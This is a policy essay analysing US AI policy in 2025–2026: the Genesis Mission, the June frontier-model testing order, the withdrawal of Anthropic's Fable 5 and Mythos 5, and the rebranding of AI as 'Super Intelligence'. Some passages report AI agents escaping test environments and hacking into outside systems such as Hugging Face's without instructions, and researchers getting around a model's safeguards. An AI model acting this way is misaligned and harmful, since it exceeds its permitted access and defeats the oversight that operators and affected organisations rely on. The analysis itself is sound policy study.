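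Trump also required the platform to meet federal standards for classified information, cybersecurity and supply chains. The department must vet outside users, control what data they can reach and make them comply with export controls. One would expect such precautions at laboratories that hold nuclear secrets. Like the Action Plan's proposal for secure data centres, the rules cover the government's own data and computers but not the frontier models that companies train on their own machines.

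### What Trump compared

Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He added that the project had been instrumental in winning World War II and had helped lay the foundation for the Department of Energy and its laboratories, so the comparison partly refers to the department's own history. He did not compare the two programmes' budgets, secrecy or organization, or claim that AI would produce a weapon as decisive as the bomb.

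The Manhattan Project had a single goal, to build an atomic bomb, and it would be obvious when it had succeeded. The Department of Energy began Genesis with 26 challenges, including delivering fusion energy faster, forecasting water supplies and digitizing eighty years of nuclear records. The Institute for Progress objected that "the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26" and urged the department to choose a handful. In July 2026 the White House instead broadened the mission, announcing challenges for more than 15 agencies on subjects including childhood cancer, veterans' health and longer-lasting roads and buildings.

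The numerical targets in the challenges are ambitious but ordinary. The department wants to bring nuclear reactors into service at least twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. For the electric grid, it wants decisions made 20 to 100 times faster and an improvement of at least 10% in cost and reliability. Officials who expected superintelligence within three years would be unlikely to organize a crash programme around a 10% improvement, though they might still want cheaper electricity.

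The two programmes also differ in secrecy. Most people who worked on the bomb did not know what they were building. Trump told officials to find opportunities for international scientific collaboration and to create fellowships that bring young researchers into the laboratories. Gil went further in a *Science* article written with the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler. According to McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, they argued that AI can be a true partner in science only if its data, methods and code are open to public scrutiny, and they wanted funding agencies to support open-source models. This position would be strange for somebody running a secret race to a decisive weapon, though such openness would not apply to the mission's classified nuclear work.

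Some parts of the programme resemble a race to superintelligence. The order promises "dramatic acceleration in AI development", as well as in its use. The head of the nuclear weapons agency hoped the mission would help give America "an unmatched strategic edge", and one of the July challenges is to speed up the design of conventional and nuclear weapon components. Most strikingly, *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) announced a consortium to "build and deploy self-improving AI models", and an AI that improves itself is the starting point of an intelligence explosion.

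The phrase probably means much less here. It comes from a law that Congress passed in July 2025, four months before Trump's order. AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404* summarizes the relevant part as "seed efforts" to develop self-improving models for science and engineering from curated data. A model that gets better at predicting crystal structures as new measurements arrive would fit this description without doing any AI research. The law provided $150 million in total for these efforts, data preparation and a cloud service for scientists. The modest funding and the lack of safety conditions suited to an intelligence explosion suggest that Congress did not intend to start one.

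Biden's officials had already proposed a similar AI programme for the Energy Department, called FASST, which never got beyond planning. The two administrations had different views on AI regulation and chip exports, but both wanted to use AI in the national laboratories. They did not need to agree on when superintelligence would arrive, because the laboratories' data and powerful computers are useful regardless of the timing.

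### The money

Trump's order provided no money, and seven of its provisions depend on Congress making funds available. Congress had already provided the $150 million and another $115 million for AI in the nuclear weapons agency. In December 2025 the department awarded $320 million, partly from this money and partly from its regular budget. It then invited researchers to compete for about $294 million more.

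The total grew much larger in July 2026, when the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) combined all the agencies' commitments. The Pentagon expected its contribution to grow from just over $200 million in fiscal 2026 to more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, according to GovConWire. The National Science Foundation committed $380 million to a network of 20 automated laboratories. Much of this money is not new. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* described it as part of an effort to reshape federal science spending. The fiscal 2027 money depends on Congress.

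The administration's budget request for 2027 gives the same impression. It rearranges the science budget much more than it expands it. The Department of Energy asked for $7.1 billion for its Office of Science, $1.1 billion less than the year before, and $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum, which would support Genesis and build AI supercomputers. According to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the request for everything under Gil rose by only $116 million, to $8.38 billion. The House spending bill that passed committee left out the new office, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not publish the text of its energy bill until 12 November.

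These sums are small compared with the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion from 1942 to 1945. The American economy produced roughly $820 billion in those four years, so the project took about 0.24% of output, and closer to 0.4% at its peak. The economy now produces about $31 trillion a year. The following table also includes Meta, one of several companies that build frontier models.

| Spending | Amount | Share of a year's American economic output |
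|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | $2 billion over four years | 0.24% on average |
| Genesis Mission, federal commitments by July 2026 | $5 billion | 0.016%, if agencies spent it all in one year |
| Meta, capital spending in 2025 | $72 billion | 0.23% |

To match the Manhattan Project's average share, the government would have to spend about fifteen times the whole $5 billion on Genesis every year, or about $74 billion. Meta alone spent about that much in 2025, much of it on data centres and servers.

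The comparison slightly understates the scale of Genesis, which uses laboratories, instruments and about 40,000 staff that the government already had, while the Manhattan Project had to build whole towns and factories. But even if the Office of Science's entire yearly budget counted as spending on Genesis, the share would still be under 0.03%.

A government could believe that superintelligence was near and still spend little, because companies were already spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project and the state might see no reason to duplicate their work. The small budget is therefore better evidence about Genesis itself than about what officials expected from OpenAI or Google. Genesis is not a state attempt to build superintelligence first. Officials could not outspend the companies with $5 billion, and IFP suggested that the department might do better as a coordinator than as a leader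 in computing.

The mission may still have taken money from other research. Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat who liked the idea of Genesis, told a hearing that cuts to the Energy Department would undermine it, according to AIP. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) says that Gil later disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. The cuts are poor evidence of what officials believe about AI. Someone who expected AI to do most research soon might cut the rest of science to pay for it, but an administration that wanted a smaller science budget and a fashionable programme would do the same.

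### Doubling science in ten years

On the day Trump signed the order, the department announced that Genesis would "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". This is the mission's best-known goal, but it is not in the order. Doubling productivity in ten years at a steady rate means growth of about 7.2% a year (2^(1/10) ≈ 1.072).

In October 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a far bolder forecast in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, predicting that AI would allow biologists to make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. This is a tenfold speed-up if 50 years of progress takes five years and 100 takes ten, but the ranges allow anything from fivefold (50 years in ten) to twentyfold (100 years in five).

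The gap is even wider in total progress. If the pace of research doubles smoothly over a decade, scientists make only about as much progress in that decade as in 14 years at the old pace, because the pace is not much faster in the early years.

| Scenario | Pace in the tenth year | Progress over ten years, at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 1× | 10 years |
| Steady growth of 7.2% a year | 2× | 14 years |
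| Steady growth of 26% a year | 10× | 39 years |
| Tenfold speed-up from the start | 10× | 100 years |

In the third row, a gradual climb to a tenfold pace would fall short of even the low end of Amodei's forecast. To meet it, the speed-up would have to come early, as he expected, since he was describing the years after "powerful AI" arrives. He did not expect a hundredfold speed-up, because experiments take time, data can be scarce, and clinical trials and regulation slow progress.

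The department's goal therefore doesn't require AI like the kind Amodei had in mind. Officials could set this goal if they expected AI to be a very good research tool that spreads through laboratories over ten years. This fits the Action Plan, which also describes AI as helping people do their work.

However, the goal doesn't show that officials rejected Amodei's forecast. Government departments tend to set cautious targets because exceeding a target looks good and missing one is a failure, so officials who expected a tenfold increase might still promise only a doubling. "Within a decade" also sets only a latest date. If powerful AI arrived in 2027 and sped up research as Amodei predicted, the department would meet its goal years early. Amodei was also forecasting progress in biology, while the department's goal covers all of science and engineering, including particle physics and reactor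 design, where progress may depend more on expensive machines.

Doubling would still be a remarkable achievement. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that American research productivity had fallen by more than 5% a year since the 1930s. They measured economic growth per unit of research effort, so the decline doesn't mean scientists were getting worse at their jobs. Growth of 7.2% a year on a measure like theirs would reverse a decline that had lasted for decades.

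Officials have described the mission's goal in different ways, which makes it hard to say what would count as success. The department's launch announcement refers to "productivity and impact", but the White House wrote in July 2026 that the aim was to double "R&D output". Agencies could double output by spending twice as much, without making research more productive. Neither announcement includes a way to measure the result.

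### The first year

The department announced its first large group of projects, 278 chosen from more than 5,000 applications, at a summit on 22 July 2026. Universities led 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. Most of these leaders were the kinds of institutions that usually win federal science grants. A project to build superintelligence would need to centre on the leading AI companies, which have the models and most of the computing power.

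On 8 October the department added 12 larger awards totaling $159 million, about $13 million each, and six smaller ones, bringing the first year's total to 297 projects. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a detailed computer model (a "digital twin") of its experimental fusion device. A team led by the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models that could help in engineering crops and microbes. Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory, will design chips that can survive radiation and extreme cold. On the same day the department announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship, according to Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*.

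Gil said that the 12 teams had "already demonstrated what is possible" when scientists combine AI with their own expertise and data. But the project descriptions describe planned work, and awards measure scientific funding rather than discoveries. One year is too short to tell whether research productivity is growing by 7.2% or at all.

Gil spoke of "the promise of Super Intelligence for science" and did not use the word "AI". The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses the term throughout, because Trump had made "Super Intelligence" the government's name for AI nine days earlier. The researchers' project titles still refer to AI. For example, a team at the University of California Irvine called its project a "Multi-agent AI Expert" for managing underground reservoirs, while the department described it as an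 "SI platform" for geothermal energy. The new fellowship is meant to train a "Super Intelligence (SI)-ready scientific workforce", according to the department's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026). Its fellows will learn to use AI in their own research, which suggests that "Super Intelligence" here does not mean machines that far exceed the best human scientists.

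## June 2026: federal testing and control of frontier models

Until the spring of 2026, Trump's officials mostly treated advanced AI as something for Americans to build, sell and use. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company thought it too dangerous for general release (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #75*). Only a small group of technology companies, banks and other institutions could use it.

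Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called the heads of Wall Street firms to an urgent meeting about the model, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* reports that concern grew when OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also had sophisticated hacking abilities.

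A criminal or a foreign intelligence service can break into a bank's systems if it finds a flaw in the software before the bank finds and repairs it. The Action Plan warned in July 2025 that frontier models might pose such risks "in the near future". Nine months later, officials could justify testing the models without forecasting what AI would become.

### Ninety days or thirty

Trump was due to sign an order on the subject on 21 May, with technology executives present. He called off the event because he disliked the text, and told reporters he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way" of America's lead over China and everyone else. An earlier outline had asked developers to give the government access to a model 90 days before its public release. After industry complained of overregulation, the order Trump signed on 2 June, without a ceremony, asked for up to 30 days.

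Both figures applied to the release of models, not their development. Under either version, while the government tested a finished model, the company could have kept using it in-house to build the next one. A 90-day wait would have reduced sales and slowed adoption, which matter most if winning means market share. The delay would have mattered less in a race to superintelligence, though developers pay for some of their training with sales revenue.

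### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Much of the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computer networks. Trump gave the Pentagon and the committee responsible for national security systems 30 days to make this a priority. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also had 30 days to issue binding instructions to civilian agencies and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would pool newly found flaws, check them and distribute fixes. Trump also wanted more hiring through the Tech Force, a recruitment scheme that had hired only ten people by late May, according to Defense One.

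For frontier models, officials had 60 days to design a process with these steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, decides after consulting other officials.
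4. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports described them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

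The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order leaves officials to define a covered frontier model. Whether a model is covered therefore depends on a secret test and the judgment of the NSA's director. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called this much discretion a "dangerous precedent" and warned on the day of the signing that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier that year, after the company insisted on limiting military use of its models.

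Trump also moved testing away from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Action Plan had given a central role. Days after the signing, officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations.

The order's section on frontier models ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security notes that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, so he gave up little. The disclaimer also covers only that section and did not limit the powers that Congress had already given the Commerce Department, which used them ten days later.

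### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards to block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few partners could use it for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

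Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The rule covered the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Later that month, it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

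Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

Anthropic objected that weaker models on the market could find the same flaws. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code. The company had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. The Center for AI Safety was more sympathetic to the government. It reasoned that Anthropic itself thought the version without safeguards too risky to release, so if people could easily get around the safeguards,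 the public version might be too risky as well.

Lutnick's legal grounds were new. Commerce often sends private letters requiring a licence for particular exports, including chipmaking equipment for China, but none had been this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer sued, and two House members from each party asked Lutnick for his evidence and criteria.

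On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to do so.

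### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked it to start with a limited release, Quartz (2026) reported. About 20 partners got the model at first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month and had not expected such severe limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

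In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" and said it should not become the long-term default. The company also reported that the strongest version of GPT-5.6 did not reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

### Licensing in practice

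In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. He had argued this at length in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created a licence. But officials were now deciding what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, and no statute explicitly allows this. Other developers had good reason to treat a request as an order after Anthropic lost its two best models overnight.

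People with quite different politics saw the policy as a form of licensing. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as a de facto, involuntary preapproval regime. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the outcome the worst kind of licensing, because officials acted after release and without clear rules.

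The administration says the process is voluntary. On the day of the signing, the White House posted that "we are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" because doing so would chill free speech and innovation. The administration can also point out that OpenAI agreed to the limited release and that both companies' models were widely available by mid-July.

Conner's argument is the stronger one for June. A company that needs the government's approval for each customer is working under something very like a licence, even if it agreed to the arrangement. It also lacks some protections that a licensing law would normally provide, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases. Both object mainly to the lack of a clear process set out in law.

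Outsiders can't tell whether the June practice has continued, because the government has kept the framework secret. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not describe it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials showed it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others the next day, and that the White House had no plans to publish it. The companies could not scan or photograph the text.

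People briefed on the White House meetings told Axios that the framework covers only closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks (*Scoop*, 2026). The framework does not clearly define "state of the art".

Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* argues that officials could publish the thresholds that trigger a review and keep the tests secret. The government already publishes the exact performance limits in its chip export rules. In September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to enforce its request for information about the framework, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The administration was still refusing to release it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*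 (2026).

### Hackers or superintelligence?

The order does not mention AGI, superintelligence or the loss of human control over AI. Its threshold is an ability that the NSA can measure now by having a model try to break into test systems. Biden's memorandum had also called for tests of harmful autonomous behaviour and of AI that develops other AI. The Congressional Research Service describes a broader shift from AI safety, such as making AI follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems against cyberattacks.

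Trump's order is about people who misuse AI. It directs the attorney general to prosecute anyone who uses AI to break into computers, but it has no provision for an AI agent that does so without instructions. OpenAI's agents soon hacked into the AI company Hugging Face in this way. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the final framework had no process for disclosing such incidents to the public.

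A second document from the same week sounds much more like the superintelligence premise. On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to replace Biden's memorandum. In it he promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". This is almost the definition of a decisive strategic advantage, and stronger than the Action Plan's talk of dominance.

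The instructions that follow are more modest. Agencies must buy the best commercial models from several suppliers, train their staff and close the "capability gap" between the AI that the public can use and the less capable AI that national security staff have. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed, which an agency would want from any software.

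It goes further than the Action Plan on protecting AI laboratories by offering help with vetting employees and securing data centres. That is some evidence of greater concern about theft, but the help goes only to "willing" companies.

Lutnick's action is the best argument that official policy assumes superintelligence is near. On a Friday evening he forced a leading American company to withdraw a product that the company said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and for two weeks officials treated the commercial model almost as a military secret. This made American AI seem less reliable to foreign customers, even though the administration wanted the world to run on American technology. Officials who thought of AI mainly as an export would hardly have done this.

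But governments also restrict other dangerous technologies. They ground unsafe aircraft and control exports of lasers and sensors with military uses. Somebody who feared only a wave of hacking could have supported everything Lutnick did, so the action is weak evidence that the government believes superintelligence is near. To use invented numbers, if a government with that belief had a 30% chance of acting this way and one without it had a 20% chance, seeing the action would raise an observer's probability that the government holds the belief from 50% to only 60%.

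The administration's quarrel with Anthropic weakens the evidence further. Transformer's article suggests that officials were not seriously frightened by the model and wanted to punish the company. That probably isn't the full explanation, because GPT-5.6 was also limited, and OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the government. But the quarrel with Anthropic may explain why it received a legal order and OpenAI received a request.

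How the episode ended fits a fear of hacking much better than a belief that superintelligence was near. Lutnick lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had improved a filter, and people around the world could then use Fable 5. If he had thought models like this would soon give their owner lasting power over other countries, a better filter would not have reassured him. His department had also spent the previous six months approving sales of advanced chips to China. Leaving open models out of the framework and supporting them in the Action Plan also make little sense if officials expect some future model to be decisive.

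The Center for AI Safety suggests that a government willing to block models over their hacking abilities could also forbid companies from fully automating AI development. Such a ban would be much stronger evidence that policy assumes superintelligence is near, because automated AI research is the usual route to an intelligence explosion. An essay Anthropic published on 4 June, *When AI builds itself*, had given officials a reason to consider one. It reported that AI was doing a growing share of the company's research and called for an option to slow or pause frontier development worldwide. Lutnick's letter reached the company eight days later, but it was about who could use two finished models.

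## September to December 2026: "Super Intelligence" becomes the official name for AI

The Action Plan, the Genesis order and the June order on frontier models never mention superintelligence. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in nearly everything they write about AI (*Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

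Agencies must use the new name in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. The old name remains in statutes and in existing regulations, contracts and grants, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Within days, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary AI standards, posted a notice that it was updating its communications.

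### A definition that covers a bookshop's website

Trump did not define "Super Intelligence" by how capable it is. He borrowed the definition of AI in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code, the same one he had used in his order of January 2025. It comes from an act of 1 January 2021, as the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Something counts as AI under this definition if:

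1. it is a "machine-based system"
2. it works towards "a given set of human-defined objectives"
3. it can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

The statute adds that AI systems take in information, turn it automatically into a model, and use the model to work out options.

A program simple enough for a student to write in an afternoon can do all this. If a federal agency ran such a program, officials would have to call it "Super Intelligence" in their next report. Suppose an online bookshop's program counts what earlier customers bought together. Of 100 people who bought a certain cookbook, 40 also bought a gardening guide and 15 bought an atlas, so when the next customer buys the cookbook, the program recommends the gardening guide. The shop's owner set the objective of selling more books, the table of counts is a crude model, and the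 recommendation changes what the customer sees on the screen.

The definition has no minimum level of ability, so it covers this program, a chatbot and a machine far smarter than any scientist. In *AI by any other name?*, a guide for people who manage companies' use of AI, Dickey also concludes that the new term covers the same technologies as the old one.

### Why word counts no longer work

The absence of "superintelligence" from the Action Plan was evidence about what its drafters believed, because they were free to use the word. Since 29 September, officials have had to write "Super Intelligence" whatever they believe. Like faster permits for data centres, the term is now equally likely under either reading of the race, so its use is not evidence for one over the other.

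Counting official mentions of superintelligence could be misleading, as the government's new website shows. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* gives the same reason for the race as the Action Plan did in July 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI": "whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem will set the global standards" and gain economic and security rewards. One of the site's initiatives is a competition in which schoolchildren use "powerful tools available today". But the site also says "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it", which someone who had not heard of the order would take for the plainest statement of the superintelligence premise that any American government had published.

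The site also applies the new name retroactively, describing Trump's July 2025 export order as promoting "The American SI Stack", although officials at the time talked about the AI stack. Anyone who wants to know what officials thought in 2025 therefore has to read the original documents, which the September order does not change.

Spelling does not reliably show whether a writer means the government's name for AI or the forecasters' idea. Officials write "Super Intelligence", but the summary at the head of Dickey's article gives the new term as "superintelligence". Chinese has no capital letters and puts no spaces between words, so a translator would normally use the same term for both. A Chinese official could easily read the website's slogan as a bid for permanent supremacy. The official could also read the definition, but slogans spread more widely.

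The order could also lead readers to make the opposite mistake and overlook an official who does expect AI far beyond human ability. If that official writes that the country must prepare for "Super Intelligence", readers may now take the phrase as just the official name for AI. The useful evidence is wording that the order doesn't change, such as "AGI", a date, a comparison with human ability, or a plan for AI that develops other AI.

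### The legal definition still to come

Trump gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days to propose a definition of "Super Intelligence" for Congress to write into law. The deadline fell on 28 November. News coverage up to early December contained no obvious sign of a proposal, although Kratsios could have submitted one without publishing it.

*Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) reports that he must consider whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the one in the statute. If he only changes the name, the definition will not show what officials expect. A definition with a threshold, such as outperforming people at most mental work, would be much more informative, because officials would have to decide whether any existing system meets it. Such a definition would also leave them without a name for the ordinary AI that most agencies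 use.

A threshold seems unlikely, given how Kratsios describes SI. In a speech to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, he linked SI to economic growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness, and argued against new international bodies that could hold back innovation. Wiley's lawyers expect these themes to shape the definition.

Congress would have a practical reason to be careful with the term. Roll Call reported that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence on the day of that speech. If Congress used nearly the same word for all AI, it would have to draft any such ban precisely, or a court might have to decide whether the ban covered the bookshop's program.

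### Did more than the name change?

The administration justifies the new name partly by what it claims AI can do. Mills reports that the order refers to AI's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", and that the administration thinks today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the name "artificial intelligence" was new. The computer scientist John McCarthy used that name in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House now objects to it because it makes the tools sound like mere imitations of human thought. The Action Plan had said that AI would complement workers. By saying that AI does more than imitate human thought, officials have moved a little closer to the forecasters' views.

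Trump has also raised his estimate of AI's importance. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on the morning of 29 September he introduced a government website that uses AI to help people find federal services, and promised not to "stifle" a technology that he says will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. AI with effects that large would be transformative by definition. However, the Action Plan had already predicted an industrial revolution, and Trump still gives no date. Britain's industrial revolution took several generations, and the country did not keep its lead. Someone could therefore agree with Trump about the size of the change but reject the whole superintelligence premise.

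The case that only the name changed is much stronger. According to Mills, Trump wanted a new name because he thinks the word "artificial" suggests a fake, and he considers the technology "actually amazing". Trump proposed the name at the United Nations about a week before he signed the order. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026), an explainer for Defense One's readers, described this as an attempt to rebrand AI with a term that experts already used for something else.

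Trump then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and Stanciuc notes that the order mentions no other consultation. If "superior intelligence", which is not a technical term, had won, the United States would presumably now be in a race for Superior Intelligence, and few people would take that name for a forecast.

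Trump also renames things often. Stanciuc points out that he had already renamed a gulf and a lake, and his administration calls the Pentagon the Department of War. Given this history, a new name for AI is not very surprising, whatever Trump believes about the technology. The order also had a political motive. Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), called it an effort to rebrand AI while others were calling for limits on its development. Changing the name takes the government little effort, and a later president can change it back just as easily.

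Read literally, the order's title is even hard to reconcile with the superintelligence premise, because inaugurating an era means announcing that it has begun. If "Super Intelligence" already exists, China has it too, because Chinese models easily meet the statutory definition. Trump calls the United States "the Leader in SI", which implies that other countries are following. In the race that Aschenbrenner described, nobody has superintelligence yet, and whoever gets it first may never have to share it.

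The White House has not used the new name consistently. The menu on the web page that carries the order lists "Lead the World in AI" among the president's top priorities and links to AI.gov. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) has the heading "Ushering in Super Intelligence", but its first sentence describes an order "to replace the term", which suggests that officials did not think they were marking the arrival of a new kind of machine.

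### The accord with six companies

A few hours before he signed the order, Trump hosted a lunch at the White House for nearly two dozen technology leaders to discuss the risks of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence that day. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it is voluntary and the government cannot enforce it.

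The accord was a response to what Basu considers the most alarming series of AI safety failures up to then. OpenAI's models had hacked into other organizations' systems, including Hugging Face's. On the day of the lunch, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. Anthropic has also disclosed that its AI agents got out of test environments and broke into outside systems, as Reuters noted in December.

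The signatories agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing" for their frontier models, including internal controls, monitoring and correction of problems, independent outside assessments, and board oversight of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. For example, internal controls should make it difficult for an AI agent to escape its test environment. If those controls fail, monitoring should catch the agent so that engineers can stop it and close the gap. An outside assessor should check whether the monitoring works, preferably before an escape, and the board should ask why the gap existed. Large banks manage risk in a similar way, but they also answer to regulators who can fine them or close them down.

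The weakness is that the companies choose how seriously to take each layer. In the OpenAI case, the New York Times reported that executives had received warnings but responded poorly. Outside assessors and an independent board would help only if executives could not dismiss them too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks was more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", so the government can still impose stricter rules.

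These incidents involved AI acting without instructions, which the June order did not address, so the accord is some evidence that the administration had begun to take loss of control more seriously. It is poor evidence about whether policy assumed superintelligence was near, because an agent that breaks out of a test and into a company's computers is a problem even if AI never becomes much more capable.

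The accord's light touch fits either reading of the race, because a government has reason to avoid burdensome rules whether it wants American companies to sell AI around the world or to reach superintelligence before China. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. He had said much the same in Paris in February 2025.

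### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and its report is due around 1 February 2027.

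*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the group's members include Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Trump also wants the group to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

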